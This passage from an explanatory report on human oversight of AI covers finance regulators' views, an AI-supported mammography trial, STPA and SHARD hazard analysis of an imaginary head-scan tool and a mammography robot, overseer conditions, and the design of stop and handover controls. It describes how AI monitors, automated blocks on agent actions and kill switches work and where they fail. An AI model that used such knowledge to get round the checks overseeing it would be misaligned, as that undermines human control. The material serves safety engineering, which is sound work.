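### Doubts among financial regulators

Finance has reached the limits of human review faster than most fields because banks are starting to use AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions by themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February 2026 discussion among an advisory group of experts from banks, technology firms and universities. Members thought it could become increasingly hard to keep a human in the loop as agents move from back-office work to dealing with markets. One member expected errors to become so numerous and varied that firms might have to monitor a system's parts in real time, as well as its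 outputs. These views do not represent the Bank's policy.

Officials have since voiced similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, went further in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), saying that requiring a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" and that firms may need more sophisticated governance. She also raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails that would slow or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

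Accountability gives senior managers a reason to build good controls, but it doesn't catch errors. If a bank names a responsible executive and changes nothing else, that executive becomes the "liability sink" that Adelard warns of. Some members of the Bank's consortium worried about emergency stops, because a kill switch that shut off a faulty system could also block payments across the financial system.

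In a June 2026 consultation report, the Financial Stability Board described boards setting limits on AI in advance, which could include banning fully automated decisions in critical business areas. It also reported that some more advanced banks "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries.

By October the Board was calling for clear, risk-based triggers that determine when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Triggers make the workload manageable. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a person needs one minute to review each. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours. If only payments above a set amount need approval, and 200 a day exceed it, the reviews would take about 3.3 hours.

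The other 9,800 payments are then in the same position as the hospital's cleared scans. A fraudster who learns the threshold can stay below it, so the bank also needs a control that doesn't depend on a reviewer, such as a cap on the daily total to any new recipient. The trigger for approval should be a rule in conventional software, because if the agent decides which payments are risky enough to need approval, no person will see the ones it wrongly judges safe.

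AI could also do the reviewing. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the June report as a step towards this, prompted by the limits of human review at scale. Adelard accepts that some AI behaviour may be too complex for conventional software to monitor. But a monitor trained on similar data can share the first system's blind spots, and someone must also oversee the monitor.

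### A division of work tested at scale

The Swedish breast-screening trial tested one way of dividing the work between radiologists and AI, with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. It never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her examination.

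In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists working with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, but it gives some reassurance that saving time by having only one radiologist read some mammograms did not harm those women.

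Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, about what one would expect from the design. With two readers each, 100 mammograms need 200 readings. If the AI gives about ten of them its top score, those ten need two readings each and the other 90 need one, for a total of 110, or 45% fewer.

The trial fits Green's demand for evidence because the researchers tested the whole arrangement on real patients. The arrangement saved time by dropping the second human reading when the AI rated the risk as low. The readers did their ordinary professional work of reading mammograms and did not have to watch a machine for rare faults. Screening mammograms can also wait for days, so there was a long time before harm could occur.

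A clinic couldn't use the 80.5% figure to justify letting the same software clear low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The figure also measures the radiologists and the AI together, so it doesn't show how often a single reader found a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk.

Copying the Swedish design would have a different effect at the imaginary hospital, where only one radiologist reads each head scan to begin with. Reading all 200 scans once and the 36 flagged ones a second time would take 15.7 hours of radiologist time a day at 4 minutes per reading, compared with 13.3 hours without the tool. However, the hospital might find more bleeds and find them sooner.

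## Analysing the hazards of human–AI interaction

A hospital can divide the work between radiologists and an AI tool, and set aside enough hours for it, but still not know how the arrangement could go wrong. Engineers use *hazard analysis* to search systematically for the ways a system could cause harm, and they can begin before anyone builds or buys it. Older methods are designed mainly to find parts that could break. They suit human–AI systems badly because a patient can be harmed even when the software, the scanner and the staff all work as planned.

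### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the components of a system, write down how each could fail, and rate each failure by its probability and severity. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the failures are independent, engineers can combine their probabilities to estimate how likely the accident is.

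At the imaginary hospital, either method would find a crashed server or a broken network link but would probably miss the following case. The supplier promised that the tool would find 90% of bleeds, and it does. One evening it misses a bleed, and the queue software moves the scan to the bottom of the list, as it does with every cleared scan. The radiologist works down the list from the top, as the protocol requires, and goes home at the end of the shift before reaching the scan. The patient dies overnight, although every part met its specification.

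Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, collect real accidents of this kind. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers from deploying, as it was meant to do when the aircraft was in the air. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and quickly increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. In another case, a Navy pilot on a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed.

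Methods that examine parts separately rely on each part behaving the same alone as it does in the system, but people often behave differently. When readers in the British breast-screening experiment had the AI's prompts, they found far fewer of the cancers it missed than when they worked alone. An engineer who put their unaided detection rate into a fault tree would have badly underestimated the risk.

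Reliability and safety are also different properties, as a diagram in a 2018 presentation from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) illustrates. If the head-scan tool crashes every afternoon and there are enough radiologists to read all the scans promptly without it, the tool is unreliable but the patients are safe. A tool that misses exactly the promised share of bleeds is reliable but may still be unsafe.

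FMEA remains useful for finding single components whose failure would cause the whole system to fail. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) describes how researchers have also extended it to human errors. The hospital still has to ask what happens when the server fails, but it also needs a way to examine how the parts affect each other.

### Losses and hazards in STPA

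*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas developed, treats safety as a problem of control. In this view, accidents happen when people or machines give commands that are wrong for the circumstances, or when the right commands don't have the intended effect. A broken part is only one possible cause of either problem. Analysts can start using STPA while the system is still a concept and add detail as the design develops.

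They begin with the *losses*, which are outcomes that the people concerned are unwilling to accept. These can include damage to a hospital's finances or reputation, but two losses are enough for this example:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or becomes disabled because treatment for a bleed came too late.
- **L-2:** A patient suffers harm from treatment for a bleed they do not have.

Next come the hazards, described as states of the whole system:

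- **H-1:** A patient with a fresh bleed is still untreated when delay starts to do harm (L-1).
- **H-2:** A patient without a bleed is receiving treatment for one (L-2).

The list leaves out "the AI misses a bleed" because that is an event in one part of the system, and it does no harm if a radiologist reads the scan soon enough. If the team listed it as a hazard, they might look only for a more accurate model and never consider the queue.

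Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy. For H-1, the constraint is that doctors must start treating every fresh bleed before delay harms the patient.

### The control structure

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands affect, and what information comes back. Anyone or anything that gives commands is a *controller*. Each controller has a way of deciding what to do and a *process model*, its picture of the current situation. A person's process model consists of beliefs, and a program's of stored data.

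A wrong process model alone can cause an accident. Thomas (2024) uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because sensors on its legs gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs produced such signals, but nobody had put this in the software requirements.

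The imaginary hospital's control structure might look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical director | Whether the tool runs, and how many radiologists are on duty | Monthly figures on waiting times |
| Safety officer | Which scanners' images the tool handles | Number of flags per scanner |
| AI tool | Marks on scans and their order in the queue | The images |
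| Radiologist | The report, and when a scan leaves the list | The images and the tool's marks |
| Emergency doctor | The patient's treatment | The report and the patient's condition |

The table shows that the emergency department eventually learns which patients had a bleed, but nobody tells the safety officer or the radiologists. They could work with the tool for years without finding out how many bleeds it misses.

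The clinical director belongs in the diagram because staffing decisions can be as dangerous as a radiologist's mistake. Harrington describes a Tennessee nurse who in 2017 gave a patient vecuronium instead of the sedative Versed, and the patient died. The nurse had years of training, but the unit was badly understaffed, and the nurse was filling in wherever the hospital needed help, with less experience of radiology than a specialist would have had. The drug-dispensing cabinet had undergone hazard analysis, but nobody had analysed these working conditions as thoroughly.

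### Unsafe control actions

Analysts next go through every command in the diagram and ask when it could lead to a hazard. An *unsafe control action* can take four forms. A controller may fail to give a needed command; give a command that is harmful in the circumstances; give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stop a command too soon or continue it too long. The last form applies only to continuous actions, such as looking through a scan, not to a single click.

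| | Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Given | Radiologist closes a cleared scan unread when it shows a fresh bleed | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | Not given | Safety officer does not stop the tool handling a scanner's images when it is missing bleeds on them | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | Too early | AI tool clears a scan before all its images have arrived, when the missing ones show a bleed | H-1 |
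| UCA-4 | Stopped too soon | Radiologist stops looking through a cleared scan before reaching the images that show a bleed | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | Continued too long | Clinical director keeps the tool off after a repair, when there are too few radiologists to work without it | H-1 |
| UCA-6 | Given | Emergency doctor starts treatment because of the tool's mark when the mark is a false alarm | H-2 |

Each entry names the controller, the form, the command and the context. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, count the link to a hazard as a fifth part.

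Whether closing a cleared scan unread is unsafe depends on the context. In the hospital's illustrative figures, 162 of the 164 cleared scans show no bleed, so closing one of those unread harms nobody. But a radiologist can't tell which two show a bleed without reading the scans. A rule that forbids closing a scan unread only if it shows a bleed would therefore be useless, and any rule that depends on the radiologist has to cover all 164.

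### From scenarios to requirements

The last step is to explain how the hazards could come about. Analysts write *loss scenarios*, which cover both the reasons for an unsafe command and the reasons a correct command might fail. They can look in four places, shown here for H-1:

- **The controller.** The radiologist closes a cleared scan unread because the tool has been right for months.
- **The feedback.** Scans that the tool never examined appear on the list without a mark, just like cleared ones, so the radiologist closes those too.
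- **The path of the command.** The radiologist passes the scan to a colleague, but the software drops it from both their lists.
- **The process itself.** The radiologist reports the bleed promptly, but the emergency department has already sent the patient home.

In the last two scenarios, the radiologist acts correctly and the patient still goes untreated, so a team that looked only for human error would miss both. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

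The scenarios lead to requirements that somebody can test:

1. The software keeps every scan on the list until a radiologist has opened all its images.
2. The list distinguishes cleared scans from scans that the tool has not examined.
3. The tool gives no result until it has received the complete set of images.
4. Each month the safety officer receives the final diagnoses of patients whose scans the tool cleared, broken down by scanner.
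5. The emergency department does not send a patient home until a radiologist has reported the scan.

Engineers can trace each requirement back to a loss. If a manager later wants to drop the third requirement because it slows the tool down, engineers can point to the record that it guards against UCA-3, which can lead to H-1 and then to a patient's death.

Requirements can also show that the division of work needs to change. The first requirement means that radiologists read all the cleared scans, which takes nearly 11 hours a day. If the hospital won't pay for that time, it has to give the tool a smaller role.

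New controls need the same analysis as the old ones, because people may not use them as intended. A radiologist in a hurry, for example, might click through the images just to make the scan disappear. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) added a monitoring dashboard to the design of an app that recommends hiking trails. When they checked the dashboard for unsafe control actions, they realised that nothing in the design ensured that an operator would look at it regularly, or keep looking after too many notifications.

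### SHARD and its guide words

STPA works backwards from losses, but analysts can also work forwards through a process and ask how each step could deviate from the plan. Chemical engineers have done this since the 1960s with *hazard and operability studies* (HAZOP), in which a team applies words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to a plant's design. *Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design* (SHARD) adapts the idea to the flow of information between parts of a computer-based system. Its five guide words are applied here to the moment when the head-scan tool sends its result to the reading list.

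| Guide word | Deviation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The step does not happen when it should | No result arrives |
| Commission | The step happens when it should not | The tool sends a result for a scanner it is not supposed to handle |
| Early | The step happens too soon | The result arrives before the images are complete |
| Late | The step happens too late | A flag arrives after the radiologist has gone home |
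| Value | The content is wrong | The tool clears a scan that shows a bleed, or marks the wrong patient's scan |

For each plausible deviation, the team records possible causes, effects, existing safeguards and recommended changes. It should do this as part of the design work rather than as an outside audit afterwards.

SHARD's guide words overlap with STPA's four forms, and both methods would catch a result sent too early. The guide word "value" draws more attention to wrong data, while SHARD has no equivalent of STPA's question about duration. STPA also makes it easier to include people outside the step, such as a director who sets the staffing.

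### MammoBot: hazard analysis during early design

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods while designing MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't hold these patients in position because of the radiation. Thermal sensors track the patient's posture, and force sensors help the arms give enough support without causing discomfort. The radiographer approves the planned movement and triggers the X-ray. The robot is a research prototype that the team has tried on a weighted mannequin and one of its own members.

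The team first mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, robot engineers and people with lived experience, and consulted a charity for people with spinal injuries. They drew the procedure as a flow diagram with eight main stages and decision points between them, and wrote 19 initial requirements. They then applied SHARD to the 18 steps and decisions in the diagram, leaving out guide words that made no sense for a given step. They rated each deviation as high, medium, low or merely an annoyance.

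| Guide word | Deviations found | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18 | 7 |
| Commission | 18 | 8 |
| Early | 12 | 7 |
| Late | 14 | 2 |
| Value | 15 | 9 |
| **Total** | **77** | **33** |

Acting too early was usually more dangerous than acting too late. Ten of the 14 "late" deviations were only annoyances, such as a patient waiting while the computer planned a movement. The two rated high were delays in stopping the robot after a fault or a request to stop. The ratings would be very different for the head-scan tool, where waiting can kill a patient, so a team can't just copy ratings from one system to another.

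The team used STPA only for actions by the radiographer and the patient. They found 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of them rated high, and seven common errors that could happen at any stage, such as misreading the system's status or trusting the automation too much. Radiographers' errors mostly involved timing, attention and interpretation. Patients were more likely to move, misunderstand an instruction or be unable to say that something hurt.

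Two of the SHARD entries show how much detail the team recorded:

| | X-ray too early | Stop request not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Step and guide word | Capture X-ray, early | Interruption, omission |
| Deviation | The X-ray starts before the patient and the arms are stable | The arms keep moving after the patient or radiographer asks them to stop |
| Possible causes | A failed interlock, a wrong readiness signal or a bypassed check | Failed speech recognition, missed screen input, an unavailable manual stop or a software error |
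| Effects | A poor image, a repeat exposure, needless radiation and discomfort | The protective stop does not begin |
| Detection and protection | Link the X-ray to signals for stable posture and readiness | Acknowledge each request, and monitor and test the stop inputs |
| Recommendation | Allow the X-ray only after verifying stable posture, patient readiness and the radiographer's confirmation | Provide several ways to stop, at least one of them safety-rated and independent of the screen |
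| Hazard level | High | High |

Using STPA, the team also identified human causes of both problems. A rushed radiographer may trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture is stable, even if every interlock works. A patient who has difficulty communicating may never ask the robot to stop. Better speech recognition wouldn't help in that case, so the team recommended a stop signal that takes very little effort to give.

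The analyses led the team to refine all 19 requirements and add eight. These are some of the changes:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second | Carry out a command only when all safety conditions are met; the one-second limit applies after that |
| Support the patient's posture to within 5 mm | Start only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time, and pause if it becomes unstable |
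| Allow an immediate pause or stop | Nobody can bypass a stop request, and it works whatever the screen is doing |
| Log session data | Include the times of posture changes, interruptions, faults and confirmations |
| (new) | Safety-critical actions need more than one step or source of confirmation |
| (new) | Show whether the system or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next stage |

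The original one-second rule is a good example of an unsafe requirement that sounds safe, because a robot that obeys instantly will also obey a command given too soon. Changing the rule took little work because the team only had to rewrite a sentence, whereas changing a finished controller would have required new software and new tests.

Some of the remedies are weaker than others. To counter the common error of trusting the automation too much, the team recommends requiring human confirmation, but people who trust the automation too much may confirm without checking. Requirements that keep the X-ray locked while the patient is moving should work better because they depend less on anyone's attention.

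Stefanakos and colleagues say that using either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. This is plausible, but their study couldn't test it, because they deliberately kept technical faults out of the STPA. They also worked from experts' assumptions and a model of the procedure. Whether the new requirements make patients safer will depend on the finished robot and on trials with people using it.

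### Veterans Affairs: analysing a system already in use

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a clinical decision support system with about 4,000 rules to give clinicians alerts, reminders and other guidance. For example, a rule might trigger a warning that a new prescription could interact with another drug. People write these rules, so the system is simpler in that respect than one that learns from data. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to the system while it was in use. They interviewed experts who knew the system and highlighted 13 unsafe control actions from a longer list.

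One hazard is that the health IT team does not fix a broken rule. This can happen because the team usually learns of a fault only if a clinician chooses to report it, and nobody systematically looks for rules that have stopped working. Clinicians may also have no reason to suspect a fault, since the only sign of a broken rule can be an alert that never appears.

Even after a report, the team may struggle to find the cause. Detailed logs disappear after 30 days, so there may be no record of when the problem began. Three or four people manage the 4,000 rules, and their job doesn't include evaluating how well the rules perform. Clinicians override about 90% of alerts, but that figure includes messages whose only button is "OK", so the VA can't tell from it how often clinicians reject advice they could have followed.

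Other information exists but does not reach the people who need it. The VA records the reason for each rule when approving it, but does not formally link that record to the rule in use. When staff investigate an incident involving a rule, the IT team gets no structured feedback. About a third of the rules come from the software vendor, and some are several versions out of date, partly because the vendor does not reliably announce updates. Many departments assume that the IT team is responsible for keeping all the rules clinically sound, but nobody formally has that job.

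Clinicians lack feedback too. If a doctor types a drug into a free-text note, the system may not check it for interactions, and nothing warns the doctor that it hasn't. In another scenario, an overloaded server silently skips some checks. The doctor sees no alert and can't tell whether the check found no problem or never ran. Radiologists at the imaginary hospital face the same difficulty when cleared and unexamined scans look alike.

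Thomas and colleagues recommend appointing a formal owner for the rules, hiring enough staff to monitor them, improving communication with the vendor and sharing the results of incident investigations with the IT team. These changes are harder to make than MammoBot's because they involve budgets, contracts and existing habits. The VA also cannot recover logs it has already deleted.

The VA's experts had the advantage of analysing a working system, so they could describe gaps that already existed, while the MammoBot team had to imagine how people might behave. An organisation should therefore repeat the analysis once people are using the system, even if it did a good one during design.

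The report does not measure how many patients the gaps harmed. To argue for earlier analysis, it cites only the top of NASA's very wide range for the cost of late fixes, though the missing logs and the lack of an owner are stronger arguments.

### AI pathologies and Adelard's four phases

STPA and SHARD help analysts ask good questions, but neither includes a list of the ways AI can fail. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems, including a model for predicting sepsis in premature babies, and found that it needed only a few adaptations. Analysts still have to know enough about AI to write realistic scenarios.

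Adelard offers a vocabulary borrowed from medicine for analysing these hazards. A *pathology* is an unwanted behaviour of the AI that can lead to an error, such as inventing facts or becoming less accurate as the incoming data change. Its *causes* lie in the algorithm, data or software and result from gaps in development or testing. Its *symptoms* are observable signs in the output or on the screen.

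For example, suppose many of the scans with bleeds in the head-scan tool's training data came from patients who already had a drainage tube. The tool might learn to detect tubes instead of bleeds. The cause would be the choice of training data, and the pathology would be reliance on the wrong feature. The symptom would be that the tool flags patients with tubes and misses bleeds in patients without them. A safety officer's audit would be more likely to reveal this than any single scan, so analysts should ask who could notice each pathology and what information they would need.

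Different kinds of AI have different pathologies. Adelard notes that a classifier may be consistently biased towards a wrong answer, but does not invent results as a language model can. Adelard recommends research to build a broad collection of pathologies and matching guide words. Until that exists, each team has to draw up much of its own list.

Adelard divides the whole analysis into four phases:

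1. **Scoping.** The team decides what counts as part of the system and reviews known problems with similar AI. The hospital should include the rota and the emergency department as well as the software.
2. **Modelling.** The team describes the system from several angles, such as its architecture, people's tasks and roles, the supply chain and the control structure. A supply-chain diagram would show who can change the model without telling the hospital.
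3. **Hazard identification.** The team uses guide words and similar prompts to challenge the assumptions in those models. STPA's unsafe control actions and SHARD's deviations fit here, along with AI pathologies and problems such as misplaced trust.
4. **Acceptance and monitoring.** The team considers the risks, checks whether it has covered enough of the possible pathologies, and decides when to repeat the analysis.

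This is a framework for organising the work, and Adelard reports no trial comparing it with other approaches. Its main benefit may be preventing a team from using one diagram for everything. The drainage-tube problem would be hard to find in a control structure, and a task analysis could easily miss a change made by the supplier.

### Limits of hazard analysis

These methods show how harm could happen, but not how often. The MammoBot team's "high" and "medium" are judgments about severity and immediacy, and STPA doesn't produce a probability for any scenario. Leveson and Thomas see this as a reason to prefer STPA, since in their view software and people do not fail at random in the way older methods assume. But the hospital still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it needs trials and records to find out whether a bleed would go unread once a day or once every ten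 years.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Harrington warns that engineers often think they can recognise design flaws that affect people simply because they are people. A team without training in human factors might blame an unread scan on carelessness and recommend a reminder. Harrington offers a set of prompts, based on research into human behaviour, that help non-specialists write better scenarios. Tests of STPA have also found only weak to moderate reliability, even when the same person repeats an analysis.

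Language models can reduce the labour of hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to help analyse their hiking app. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. GPT-4o could process all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The researchers then chose three hazards to work on, and still had to judge which suggestions were relevant. Like a radiologist with 164 cleared scans, a tired reviewer facing 1,159 suggested hazards may stop checking each one carefully.

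No analysis can be shown to have found everything. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA covers all potential causal factors because it includes software and operators, and that in every comparison it found everything the older methods did and more. Those are strong claims from the people who developed the method. The VA report, which they co-wrote, says more cautiously that its list of unsafe control actions should not be considered exhaustive. A fully completed table proves that the analysts considered each command, but not that they thought of every context in which it could be dangerous.

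An analysis applies only to the system the analysts had in mind. If MammoBot's builders depart from the design, the SHARD tables may no longer describe the robot. An AI update is easier to overlook than a change to the robot's design, because the people, commands and screens can all stay the same. The imaginary hospital should therefore repeat at least the affected parts of its analysis when it installs a new model or scanner, changes its staffing, or starts using the tool for a different group of patients. It should do the same after a serious error that none of its scenarios describes.

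## Designing what overseers can see and do

A hazard analysis may result in a rule that a radiologist must open every scan the AI tool has cleared, but a radiologist can follow that rule and still miss bleeds. To protect the patient, they also have to notice the bleed, trust their own reading over a tool that is usually right, and get help to the patient in time. Whether they succeed depends heavily on screens, rotas and targets that other people designed.

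### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions. *Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects in a way that matters. *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects.

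| Condition | What the hospital must supply | What its absence looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Controls that move a scan, correct a report or stop the tool | A radiologist moves a cleared scan up the list, and the software moves it back down |
| Epistemic access | The images, the patient's notes, and the tool's weaknesses and current status | Nobody tells the radiologists that the supplier updated the model last week |
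| Self-control | Reasonable hours, breaks and some variety | After a hundred normal scans, a radiologist looks at the images without taking them in |
| Fitting intentions | Targets and managers that reward finding errors | A radiologist whose pay depends on the number of reports closes each cleared scan after a glance |

None of the four can make up for the lack of another. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, someone overseeing a university admissions system could have the first three and use them to push down applicants of colour. They also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a broken stop button or the chance to object in a workplace that ignores overseers' objections by default.

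Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also the conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome. Organisations can therefore use them to check whether they have created a "liability sink". If a hospital can't show that its radiologist had the power, knowledge and self-control to catch a bleed, it can't fairly blame them for missing it. Overseers seem to sense this. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, people who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and felt they had less to do with its crash, than people who had a choice.

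Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot may need a stop button while an admissions tool may only need a way to disregard its advice. Their list of conditions can help designers find what is missing from a design, but it can't show that the design works.

### A cleared scan, from first doubt to correction

Gaube and colleagues divide the overseer's work into smaller steps. They treat monitoring as a search for cues, in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. The relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer must then be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

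Suppose the head-scan tool clears the scan of a 70-year-old who fell at home, but the images show a thin layer of blood just inside the skull.

- **Is the cue available?** The blood is in the images, and the patient's notes mention the fall and a blood-thinning drug. If the notes are in another program that takes a minute to open, a busy radiologist may never see them.
- **Does the radiologist notice it?** A thin layer of blood next to bright bone is easy to overlook, especially at the wrong contrast setting.
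- **Do they interpret it correctly?** The radiologist sees a pale line and has to decide whether it is blood. The tool's "clear" makes the harmless reading more tempting. A radiologist who has seen the tool's earlier misses is better prepared to doubt it.
- **Are they able to act?** They need permission to overrule the tool, the skill to be sure of the finding, and the willingness to ring a busy emergency doctor about it.
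- **Is the action feasible?** A phone call helps only if the patient is still in the building or somebody can reach them.

Adelard's account of how people handle errors covers what happens after the first doubt. The full sequence has eight activities, which in this case might occur in the following order.

| Adelard's activity | The cleared scan |
|---|---|
| Problem detection | The radiologist thinks the pale line looks odd |
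| Problem indication | They mention it to a senior colleague |
| Error investigation | The two compare the scan with last year's and read the notes |
| Error detection | They conclude that the line is blood and the tool missed it |
| Error indication | They ring the emergency department and report the miss to the safety officer |
| Error control | Doctors treat the patient, and the safety officer stops the tool clearing scans from that scanner |
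| Error explanation | The supplier finds that the model is poor at detecting thin bleeds |
| Error correction | The supplier retrains the model, and the hospital tests it before using it again |

Two of the eight consist of telling somebody, and designers can easily forget them. Once the patient is on the way to surgery, the radiologist has no immediate reason to report the miss, and without a report the safety officer doesn't learn about it. A button in the reading software that sends the scan to the safety officer would make reporting much easier. Adelard also wants operators to challenge the system even when an investigation might find nothing wrong, so the hospital has to accept some false alarms from its staff.

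The hospital should let people stop the tool as soon as they suspect a problem, without first having to prove what is wrong, because the patient can't wait for the supplier to explain it.

### What to show the overseer

The hospital could display the tool's confidence in each result, so that radiologists can start with the doubtful scans. This is a sensible use of limited time, but Adelard warns that a confidence value is at best an approximation and that nobody should read it as a probability. It usually comes from the same model as the result, so it may be high even when the result is badly wrong. If the tool was unsure about one of the day's two missed bleeds and confident about the other, sorting by confidence would put the first at the top of the list and the second at the bottom.

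Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal method, *conformal prediction*. The system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Researchers have found that this improves accuracy on some tasks. But the guarantee holds only on average, over many cases that resemble those used for calibration. At 95%, the system could still leave out the right answer for ten of the hospital's 200 scans, and the guarantee could fail altogether if the hospital changed scanners.

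Explanations of AI outputs are more popular than the evidence justifies. A highlighted region or a list of reasons can give the overseer something to check. However, Adelard says that current AI technologies can't meaningfully explain their outputs, although simpler models such as decision trees come closer. Citing studies from 2022 to 2026, Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation may be wrong or anchor the reader on the AI's answer.

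When the tool misses a bleed, it has no region to highlight. A better display for cleared scans might show which images the tool processed, whether any were missing, and what kinds of bleed it has missed before. A radiologist can use these facts without having to trust the tool's explanation of its own output.

Radiologists need time to check the patient's notes or an earlier scan, which the AI reading the current scan never received. Software sold as a way to save that time can undo the benefit of checking. If a second AI model summarises the notes and leaves out the patient's fall, the radiologist sees two reassuring outputs and isn't warned about the fall.

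It also matters whether people judge before or after seeing the tool's answer, but in the heart-sound experiment, asking them to judge first did not stop them from giving up correct answers. The hospital could prevent this by locking the radiologist's first answer and sending any disagreement to a second radiologist, who would not know which answer came from the tool. With six disagreements a day at 4 minutes each, the second readings would take 24 minutes a day (illustrative figures). But the first radiologist would also have to read every cleared scan properly, so only a hospital that has already set aside the hours for that could use this method.

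### Stopping the tool and taking over

According to Adelard, a system that detects a problem must either reach a safe state or hand over to something else. Conventional software usually can't do the AI's job, so any handover will probably be to a person. The usefulness of a stop button therefore depends on the staff available to take over when someone presses it.

At a hospital that has cut its radiologists to two shifts a day, they can read only 80 of the day's 200 scans (all figures are illustrative). If the hospital switches the tool off completely, the radiologists read scans in order of arrival and would see, on average, 8 of the day's 20 bleeds. If the hospital stops the tool from clearing scans but still lets the tool move suspicious ones to the front, the radiologists read all 36 flagged scans and 44 others, and would see 18 or 19 of the bleeds. The partial stop is much safer if the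 fault affects only clearing, but its advantage shrinks or disappears if the flags have also become unreliable. Designers should provide both kinds of stop and tell staff when to use each.

Neither stop helps patients whose scans the tool has already cleared. Nor does restoring last month's model, because this morning's results stay the same. The stop function should also return to the reading list every scan the tool has cleared since the fault began. The hospital should test it on a well-staffed day, since an untested button may turn out to be a pseudo-option.

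A person taking over from an AI system needs to know its state, what has changed recently and the conditions it was working under. If a tool that examines scans fails at night, the radiologist on duty needs to know when it stopped, which scans it had not examined and which patients have waited longest. "AI service unavailable" is a poor message because it includes none of this information.

A clear rule for when to hand control to a person also helps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. An automated check blocks the agent's risky actions. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval if the agent can't make progress. The user gets control when something unusual is happening, perhaps after an hour of doing something else, so a summary of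 the blocked actions would be as important as the rule.

The hospital also needs rules for handing control back to the tool. It could let any radiologist stop the tool but only the safety officer restart it, because a premature restart can hide bleeds, which is worse than the delay that a needless stop mostly causes. The safety officer should have a deadline for deciding, so that the tool does not stay off too long. After the restart, the tool should handle only new scans, and the list should show where the change happened.

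### What overseers asked for in the workshops

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people to oversee an AI and then design a better interface for the job. They ran four workshops of three people each. Six participants came from computer science and six from psychology, and all were between 20 and 32 years old and had experience grading students' work. They received 82 answers that an AI model had graded, along with sample solutions, and had 20 minutes to check the grades, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

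Most began by regrading everything and comparing their marks with the AI's, although their job was to oversee it. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, such as unusual answers, tests with zero or full marks, and students just below the pass mark.

They asked for four things:

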